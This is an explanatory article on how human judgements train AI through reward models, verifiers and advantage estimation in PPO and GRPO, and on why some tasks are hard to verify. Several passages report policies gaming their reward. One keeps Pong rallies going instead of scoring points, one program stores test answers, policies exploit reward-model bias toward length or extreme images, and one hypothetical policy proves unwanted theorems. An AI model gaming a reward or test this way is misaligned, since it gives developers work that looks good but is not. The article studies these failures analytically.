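# Reward models, advantage functions and the human time needed to train AI on hard-to-verify tasks

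## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on tasks whose results no program can score, such as summarising a document or answering an open question. People compare samples of the system's work and say which is better. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and training then adjusts the system to produce work that the second model scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it to turn language models that have only learned to continue text into assistants that respond to people's requests.

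One training run can produce a million pieces of work, more than people will read carefully, so training has to rely on a much smaller number of human judgements. Whether that number must grow as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks matters for both cost and safety, because a system trained on careless judgements learns whatever those judgements happened to favour. The answer depends on the details of how judgements become a training signal, which a single example can show.

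### One post, two summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, with someone he met at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle to the beach, and he wonders what to bring.

The prompt, x, is the text the model receives, and the response, y, is the summary it writes. The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible response. It writes a summary by sampling from this distribution, so the same post can yield a different summary each time. A reward is a number assigned to a response. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its responses have a higher reward on average.

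One model's summary of the post in the study described a trip to the beach with a girl the writer had met a few days before, and included his question about what to bring. Another model's summary included that this was his first date, that it was the next day, that they would cycle, and that he was nervous. Both summaries are accurate, and most readers would probably prefer the second, but it is hard to write a program that would make the same judgement. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only by imitation. It matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

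So the researchers used people, in a cycle of five steps:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. This gave the starting policy.
2. They drew several summaries of each post from the policy and from other sources, and paid labellers to read two at a time and pick the better one. The test was how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who would never see the post itself.
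3. They trained a reward model on these choices. It is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which takes in a post and a summary and puts out one number.
4. They let the policy summarise more posts, scored every summary with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to make high-scoring summaries more probable.
5. They collected new comparisons, some of them on the improved policy's summaries, and went round again.

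Labellers compare responses rather than grade them because people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Choosing between two answers is also often easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of the method.

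### From a choice to a score

A labeller supplies a choice between two responses, and PPO needs a number for each. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into ratings. It gives each item a positive strength p, and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, shows the step to the form that RLHF uses. Write each strength as an exponential, p = eʳ, divide top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential, and the result is

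P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the reward model, the researchers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction was bad. For a comparison in which the labeller chose y_w and rejected y_l, it is

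loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the second beach summary a score of 1.3 and the first 0.5. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the second summary 69% of the time. If the labeller does choose it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and the training step widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the labeller chooses the first summary, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the step narrows the gap in proportion to 0.69. If a hundred labellers judge the same pair and 69 choose the second summary, the total widening is proportional to 69 × 0.31 and the total narrowing to 31 × 0.69. These are equal, so the gap stays the same.

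The gap between two responses' scores therefore measures how reliably people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is in any other sense. A small blemish that every labeller notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that only four in ten catch.

The formula also has to account for carelessness. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two scores grows, but people misclick and lose concentration however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

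### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.3 and 10.5. The gap is still 0.8, so the prediction and the loss don't change. The same is true for any other number, and the number can differ between prompts, because the loss only compares summaries of the same post. Two reward models whose scores differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt therefore fit the human data equally well, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

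So if a summary of the beach post gets a reward of 2 and a summary of a post about a lost dog gets 1, that is no evidence that the first summary is better. Developers usually set the zero point of the scale by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which adds no information.

The missing level is harmless for training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same best policy. The explanation requires the other half of the training objective, a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point.

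### Optimising the policy, and holding it back

In the fourth step, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises or lowers that summary's probability according to its advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the policy's average for the same prompt. Without a constraint, this process would push the policy toward whatever summaries score highest, even if they were very different from those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable.

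Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. Take a response that the trained policy has written, divide its probability under the trained policy π by its probability under the starting policy π_ref, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the responses that the trained policy writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. RLHF subtracts it from the reward, so that each response in effect earns

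r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with a coefficient β that sets how strongly the penalty bites. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. Imagine a summary of 40 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and suppose training has made each token 10% more probable than it was. The whole summary is then about 45 times as probable as before, the logarithm is 3.8, and the penalty takes 0.19 off its score.

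Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this term. It keeps the policy from settling on a single type of answer, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model saw in training. Keeping them close guards against over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising while quality falls.

The best policy under this combined objective has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

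π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If every score for a prompt goes up by the same amount, such as 10, the exponential and Z(x) grow by the same factor, so the policy does not change.

The formula also implies that, for two responses to the same prompt, the optimum multiplies their starting odds by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. With a gap of 0.8 and β = 1, that is a factor of 2.2. With β = 0.05 it is e¹⁶, or about nine million, so at the optimum the model almost always produces the higher-scoring response rather than the other, even though 31 labellers in a hundred would prefer the other. A training run of limited length may not reach the optimum, but it moves towards it, and small differences in score have a large effect along the way.

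Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), solves the formula for the reward, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, and fits the policy directly to the human comparisons. DPO needs no scoring step or reinforcement learning loop, but it relies on the same assumptions about how people choose.

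### Why people do not score every response

In the simplest form of RLHF, a person would read each response and type in a reward, with no reward model. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, rejected this as impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They were training simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Labellers compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, making 700 comparisons for the robots and 5,500 for each Atari game, which the policy played for 50 million timesteps. Each Atari clip lasted 25 timesteps, so the labellers saw at most 275,000 timesteps per game, about half of one per cent, and the reward model supplied rewards for the rest. On most tasks, robots trained with 700 human judgements did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and on Qbert the policy trained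 on human labels never got past the first level.

The team had to keep collecting those judgements during training. When they collected all of them at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and one policy learned to keep rallies going in Pong rather than win points.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarization on a larger scale. They gathered 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Labellers read at most 130,000 summaries for these comparisons, while the reward model scored a million in each of the main training runs. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

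*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) widened the task from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. The resulting model was InstructGPT, whose three-stage recipe became the standard. About 40 contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons from one careful reading. Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

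The number of responses to be scored was only part of the reason InstructGPT needed a reward model. Each of its reinforcement learning runs used 256,000 responses, and people had ranked roughly that many, since 33,000 prompts with four to nine responses each come to between 132,000 and 297,000. But the policy changes as it trains, and the responses that need scoring do not exist until the latest version has written them. Labellers working directly would have had to score each batch as the computer produced it, and do so again for every run. Ouyang and colleagues instead used a single reward model to train policies of three sizes.

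A reward model can stand in for human labellers only as well as it predicts their choices. In the InstructGPT data, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of choices by the labellers they were trained on and about 70% of choices by labellers they had never seen. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so on pairs like these, a reward model predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have.

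### When a program can give the reward

Some tasks need no reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it, and if the task is to write code, tests can check the code. Such a program is called a verifier, and training on its output is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term dates from work in autumn 2024 on Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models, according to the RLHF Book. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then made the method popular.

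The policy, the sampling and the update work much as they do in RLHF, but the reward comes from a verifier, which usually gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. It judges every response in the same way and needs no labeller. People still have to find problems with trustworthy answers or write good tests, but after that each extra judgement takes only computing time. A verifier can't score tasks like the beach summary, which has no answer key.

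Developers in 2026 therefore use both. The RLHF Book describes a sequence that starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, by RLHF or a related method such as DPO, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLVR improves performance in domains like mathematics and code.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a newer approach that combines reward models and verifiers more closely. An ordinary reward model gives a score without reasoning, which makes it easier for a policy to fool, and a rule-based verifier is useless without a correct answer to check against. The researchers first use RLVR to train a language model to judge responses, reasoning in writing before it gives a verdict. This judge then compares several responses from a second model,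 the policy, and its verdicts become the policy's reward, including on instruction-following tasks that no verifier can score. In their tests, this did better than both RLHF with an ordinary reward model and RLVR with a rule-based verifier. No labeller compared responses to train the judge, so its verdicts on open-ended tasks depend on a skill it learned on tasks with checkable answers.

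## What makes a task hard to verify

A task can be hard to verify because people disagree about what a good answer is, or because checking the answer takes a long time. A reader can finish a summary of the beach post in half a minute, but two readers can still disagree about whether it needed to mention that the young man was nervous. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, rests on firm mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what a correct proof is, but someone has to read the 1,147 pages of this one to check it. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

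AI researchers call both tasks hard to verify, or "fuzzy", because no program can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably. But the tasks differ in a way that matters a great deal for training. Experts could settle whether the proof is correct by spending more hours reading it, whereas spending more hours on the summary would mostly give them more opinions about it.

### Why checking can be hard

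Some tasks are hard to verify because there is no agreed standard for judging the result. Two careful readers can prefer different short stories without either being wrong, and asking a hundred more would only show which story is more popular.

Noisy judgement looks similar to differences in taste in the data, but adding judges can correct for it. A right answer exists, and each judge sometimes misses it. If every judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them doesn't help. An agreement rate, such as the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers, doesn't separate differences in taste from errors. The Bradley–Terry model treats both the same way, as a smaller gap between two scores.

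Other tasks have a clear standard and competent judges, but each judgement takes hours of an expert's time. Still others have a clear result, but it arrives too late to train on. For example, it takes years to find out whether people who follow a new diet are healthier.

Finally, some work may be impossible for any person to assess, however long they have. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024) described supervising hard tasks as sorting responses into two classes without access to the true labels. His examples were judging which of two responses is better, whether a statement is true, and whether an AI agent harmed anyone over a long series of actions. Developers can still pay people to answer such questions, but Leike expected this to stop working.

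That would also make it hard to measure progress. Researchers can check a judgement against what happens, for instance by running the code, or they can pay someone more expert for a better label. Leike expected both methods to stop working eventually, because there would be nobody more expert to hire, and letting an agent carry out a plan to see whether it is harmful could cause the harm.

Leike used "fuzzy" for tasks that may have no single correct answer, and he also assumed that a true label exists but can't be obtained. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about measuring AI systems on software tasks, separates the two cases. A task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because it is hard to tell whether the work meets a clear goal.

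### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei connects these differences to training. He first notes that checking and solving can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

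From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
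4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

One of Wei's examples has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests large numbers of solutions, searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. A program can measure every proposal, and a slightly smaller hexagon gets a slightly better score. Wei explains the law by arguing that neural networks learn most under these conditions, because training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information.

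Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a shorter list, in which an AI system can practise a task if it can start a fresh attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and have an automated process reward each one. The first condition adds to Wei's list. A company's five-year plan fails it, because the company can't go back and try another plan over the same five years. For tasks that don't meet the conditions, Karpathy thinks developers must hope that skill carries over from other training or rely on imitation, which he considers weaker.

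A task can fail these conditions even when checking an answer is much faster than producing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) judges verification by whether it takes less effort than solving the problem, which is a sensible test for someone deciding whether to use an AI system's answer. Training requires scoring many answers, so the total checking time matters too. Suppose a referee spends 40 hours checking a proof that took its author two years, or about 4,000 working hours. Checking takes a hundredth of the time, but scoring a million such proofs would still take 40 million hours.

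Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

### Five tasks

Short stories are hard to verify because there is no objective standard for how good they are. A story is quick to read, and a developer can hire many readers at once, but they will disagree about its quality. The developer can get around this by deciding whose taste counts, such as that of one magazine's editors. The policy then learns to write what those editors like, which isn't the same as learning to write well but may be good enough for the developer's purpose.

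Scientists largely agree on what makes a good experimental plan, and an expert can notice a missing control group within an hour. But someone has to run the experiment to find out whether it teaches anyone anything, which may take months. Even then, the outcome is a noisy measure of the plan's quality, because a well-designed experiment can find nothing and a careless one can succeed by luck. Running experiments to judge their plans is therefore slow, noisy and hard to scale.

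Only part of a large code change is easy to verify. Tests can run in parallel and show within minutes whether the program still does what it did before. But an expert has to read the new code for hours to judge whether other engineers will be able to maintain it, and some security holes are discovered only when an attacker finds them. If a policy's reward comes only from the tests, it isn't rewarded for writing code that people can maintain.

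A doctor can often check medical advice against a written standard, so the obstacle is the doctor's time. Using patients' recovery as the reward instead would work poorly, because most people with a cold get better whatever advice they receive, and some seriously ill patients get worse after excellent advice. Giving patients a million untested answers to collect that reward would also be wrong.

A five-year business strategy has nearly every problem that makes a task hard to verify. The owners may disagree about what they want, the result comes late, luck affects it heavily, and nobody can repeat the attempt. The company can check some parts sooner, such as a sales forecast for the first six months, but a correct forecast doesn't show that the rest of the strategy is sound.

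### Why costly checks may give way first

Money solves only some of these problems. If an expert needs four hours to check an experiment plan for design errors, checking 500 plans takes 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year, which is expensive but possible. Developers can then train a reward model on these judgements, holding some back to measure how often a cheaper judge is wrong. Spending the same 2,000 hours on short stories would give a better picture of what readers like, but readers would still disagree. The results of the five-year strategy would still take five years to observe, whatever the budget.

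A developer can also train on cheaper tasks and pay experts only to test whether the skill carried over. Mathematical proof may be an example. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, were too hard for AI to solve in real time. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said of the long proofs that training would produce. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, as The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported. Three former winners of the contest graded its proofs. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad, but it disclosed little about the method, so outsiders can't tell how much human grading the training used.

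The third way is to replace a check that takes people a lot of time with one that takes them little. Mathematicians can do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a long time, but AI systems now do it too. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

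### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Human review is far slower. Experts usually need months or years to accept a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even at one month for each group of papers, a single expert would need 31 years to review the release, and few mathematicians could judge work in more than a handful of its fields.

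About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version. Readers have to check the rest, and they quickly found problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawals reflect only problems found within a day, so they are little guide to how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

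Even if every result had a Lean proof, people would still have to judge whether it was new and worth having. Some of the manuscripts are also hard to follow. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the one about a favourite problem of his. If a developer rewarded a policy only for proofs that Lean accepts, the policy could earn a high reward by proving thousands of theorems that nobody wants or can read.

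### When the verifier is wrong

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from what the code states, but people have to check that the code states the theorem in the paper. Hindustan Times reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the code with the paper for the Navier–Stokes proof and found that they did not correspond. Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but it means that Lean's check of the code did not verify the paper.

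Software tests can pass bad programs and fail good ones. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the tests try it on three short lists. A program that just stores the three answers will pass. If the tests also expect a particular error message that the instructions never mentioned, a correct sorting function will fail. Training then rewards the first program and discourages the second, and running the tests again won't reveal the mistake because they produce the same wrong result every time. In Wei's terms, the task is fast and scalable to check but fails on low noise. Someone has to inspect the tests to find that out, so even a "verifiable" task takes human time.

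### Is verifier's law a finding?

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems, have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because if researchers mostly build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to check, we learn little about other tasks from the solved benchmarks. *Benchmarking Real Work* raises the same concern about HCAST, a collection of software tasks for measuring AI systems. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so HCAST includes few of them, and long projects are more likely to be fuzzy. Scores on its long tasks may therefore overstate what AI systems can do with long projects in general.

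The law is also difficult to refute. A computer can instantly check a proposed factorisation of a 600-digit number by multiplying the factors, but no publicly known method makes it practical to find the factors of a well-chosen number of that size. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this. The example doesn't refute Wei's law, because the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and often nobody knows in advance which tasks those are.

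Factorisation lacks the fifth property, because a near miss scores zero, just as a wild guess does. Wei suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems to get a smoother score, but if the policy never succeeds, the average is also zero. A task's verifiability can therefore depend on how good the policy already is. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models from a three-year period attempted to reproduce the same piece of research. The attempts improved steadily, but the earliest were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable at the time.

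Verifier's law is better read as a summary of experience with a plausible explanation than as an established regularity. It still fits what many people in the field expect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed about half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas.

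### Subjective tasks were always trainable

A more basic objection to dividing tasks by whether a program can check them is that RLHF has trained models on subjective tasks, such as summarisation in Stiennon and colleagues' work, from the start. DeepSeek trained R1 with rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and with reward models for general requests. A reward model also meets Karpathy's condition that an automated process can reward each attempt. People can often recognise good fiction without being able to write it, so they can provide the judgements needed for this kind of training.

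The objection is correct that a task can be trained without a verifier, but how far that training can go is still disputed. A correct sudoku checker gives the right verdict however many grids the policy tries, whereas a reward model for short stories becomes less reliable as the policy's stories move away from those the reward model was trained on. This is consistent with Wei's law, in which verifiability is a matter of degree. How long training remains useful on a subjective task depends on how accurately the reward model can rank the policy's outputs as they improve.

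## The advantage function and credit for single steps

PPO uses advantages, so it makes a summary that scores 0.6 more probable if the policy averages 0.4 on that post, and less probable if the policy averages 0.9. The effect of a small gap in score depends on how the algorithm estimates that average and how it scales the difference from it. On long tasks, developers would also like an advantage for each step, which is much harder to estimate.

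### Value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning describes a policy as taking an action a in a state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is what the policy writes next, which can be one token, one step of reasoning or a whole response. The definition of the advantage uses two averages:

- The value V(s) is the average total reward that the policy will earn from state s onwards.
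- The action value Q(s, a) is the average total reward that it will earn if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual.

The advantage is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a policy writes one of three summaries of the beach post. Half the time it writes a plain one with a reward of 1, 30% of the time a detailed one with a reward of 2, and 20% of the time an inaccurate one with a reward of 0. The value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1, so the advantages are −0.1, 0.9 and −1.1. The plain summary gets a positive reward, but training makes it less likely because that reward is below the policy's average.

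Advantages also change as the policy improves. If the policy later writes the detailed summary 80% of the time and the plain one 20% of the time, the value is 1.8. The detailed summary's advantage has then dropped from 0.9 to 0.2, even though its reward hasn't changed.

### Why a constant changes nothing

Let J be the policy's average reward on a prompt x, which is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over every possible response y. Training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient, ∇J, the direction in which J increases fastest. No computer can go through every possible response, so the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from samples. The rule that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π makes this possible:

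∇J = Σ r · ∇π = Σ π · r · ∇log π = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)],

where E is the average over responses that the policy itself writes. So the algorithm samples some responses, finds the direction that would make each one more probable, and moves along it in proportion to the reward.

Now subtract a number b from every reward for the prompt. This number, called a baseline, can depend on the prompt but not on the response. It changes the gradient by

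E[b · ∇log π] = b · Σ ∇π = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either, because that is the same as subtracting a negative baseline. The RLHF Book gives the general version, in which the baseline can differ between states. If the baseline is V(x), the number that multiplies each gradient direction is the advantage.

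A small example shows why algorithms subtract a baseline even though doing so leaves the average gradient unchanged. In this example, a policy writes only the two beach summaries with scores of 1.3 and 0.5, each half of the time. A single parameter θ sets the probability of the better one to σ(θ). The gradient of the log probability is +0.5 for the better summary and −0.5 for the other. Increasing θ makes the better summary more probable.

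| Rewards used | Push after sampling the better summary | Push after sampling the other | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 0.5 | +0.65 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| 11.3 and 10.5 (10 added) | +5.65 | −5.25 | +0.20 |
| 0.4 and −0.4 (mean subtracted) | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

With 10 added, half of the samples give a large push in the wrong direction, and the algorithm needs many samples before the average comes out near 0.20. Subtracting the mean makes every sample give the right push. Real policies produce many different responses, so some variation remains, but much less of it.

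If the algorithm computes its baseline from the same scores, adding a constant to them raises the baseline by the same amount, so the constant cancels before any averaging. It therefore does not matter that preference comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores. The constant cancels only if it is the same for every response to the prompt. If a reward model adds 0.1 only to long responses, the policy learns to write longer ones.

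### How PPO and GRPO estimate the average

PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict V(s) at every token. This network is usually another copy of the language model, and it learns from the rewards that the policy's responses receive. Suppose it predicts 0.9 before a three-sentence summary begins, 0.8 after the first sentence and 1.2 after the second, and the finished summary then scores 1.3. The sentences get advantages of −0.1, +0.4 and +0.1. These add up to 0.4, the final score minus the first prediction, so they divide the whole summary's advantage among its sentences. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which combines prediction errors over several steps.

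PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to updates from the batch.

The value function is expensive, because developers have to hold and train another large model, and the RLHF Book notes that research hasn't established the best way to train one. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced an alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

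A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages equal GRPO's before division, multiplied by a constant that is 4/3 for a group of four responses.

If every response in a group gets the same reward, they all have an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With right-or-wrong rewards, this becomes more common as the policy improves. In one training run in *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off at the same time.

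### Four answers, early and late

Suppose a policy answers a prompt four times, and a reward model scores the answers 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.174. Later in training, the policy no longer writes anything as bad as the fourth answer, and four new answers score 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.60. The mean is now 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.014.

| Answer | Early score | Early advantage | Later score | Later advantage |
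|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.73 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the early group, the policy mainly learns to avoid answers like D. The probabilities of A, B and C rise by fairly similar amounts, so the order among them has little influence, and a reward model that swapped the scores of A and C would do almost no harm.

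Answer D's advantage is also nearly as low as it can go. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that when one response's reward falls without limit, its advantage approaches a fixed number and the advantages of the other responses in the group all approach the same positive number. For a group of four, with the standard deviation calculated as it is here, those limits are −1.73 and +0.58. If D were dangerous rather than just poor and scored −100, training would push the model away from it with almost the same strength.

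In the later group, the policy learns from score differences of 0.02. Answers A and C differ by 0.04 in both groups, but the gap between their advantages grows from 0.23 to 2.83, which is about twelve times as large. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, a gap of 0.04 means people would choose A over C 51% of the time. A reward model's scores can easily be wrong by more than 0.04.

The update would be just as strong if the differences were pure noise, because the squares of a group's normalised advantages always add up to the number of responses, four in this case, unless all the rewards are equal. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, since A is as likely as C to benefit from them, but consistent errors don't. If the reward model gives slightly longer answers an extra 0.02, then once the large differences in quality are gone, the policy mostly learns to write longer answers.

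### The case against dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others. Reinforcement learning often normalises advantages over a whole batch, but GRPO normalises them separately for each prompt. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore gain weight, because nearly all their rewards are the same and the standard deviation is small. Their version, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

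With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation has a modest effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update is then proportional to the standard deviation, which for a group of eight answers is 0.33 if they split 7–1 and 0.5 if they split 4–4. Without the division, the update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, 0.11 against 0.25. The division therefore raises the relative weight of the 7–1 group by a factor of about 1.5, but the evenly divided group still counts for more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates the problem when it claims that the formula gives most weight to prompts that are almost decided, such as one whose answers split 7–1.

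A reward model supplies graded scores, which have no such limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get the same advantages after division, although the differences in quality are ten times as large in the first. In the paper's diagnostic run on open-ended tasks, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. With two responses per prompt, normalisation discards the size of the difference and keeps only its sign, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026).

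*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the consequences for image generation. Reward models gave visually similar images almost the same score, normalisation magnified the small differences, and the policy drifted towards extreme images that exploited the reward model. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage".

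The damage can be severe on long tasks where success is rare. When every attempt fails, the main reward is always zero, so any small extra reward accounts for all the variation within the group, and the division scales it up to a full-sized update. In experiments with agents on such tasks, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that the division alone made the difference between catastrophic and harmless training runs.

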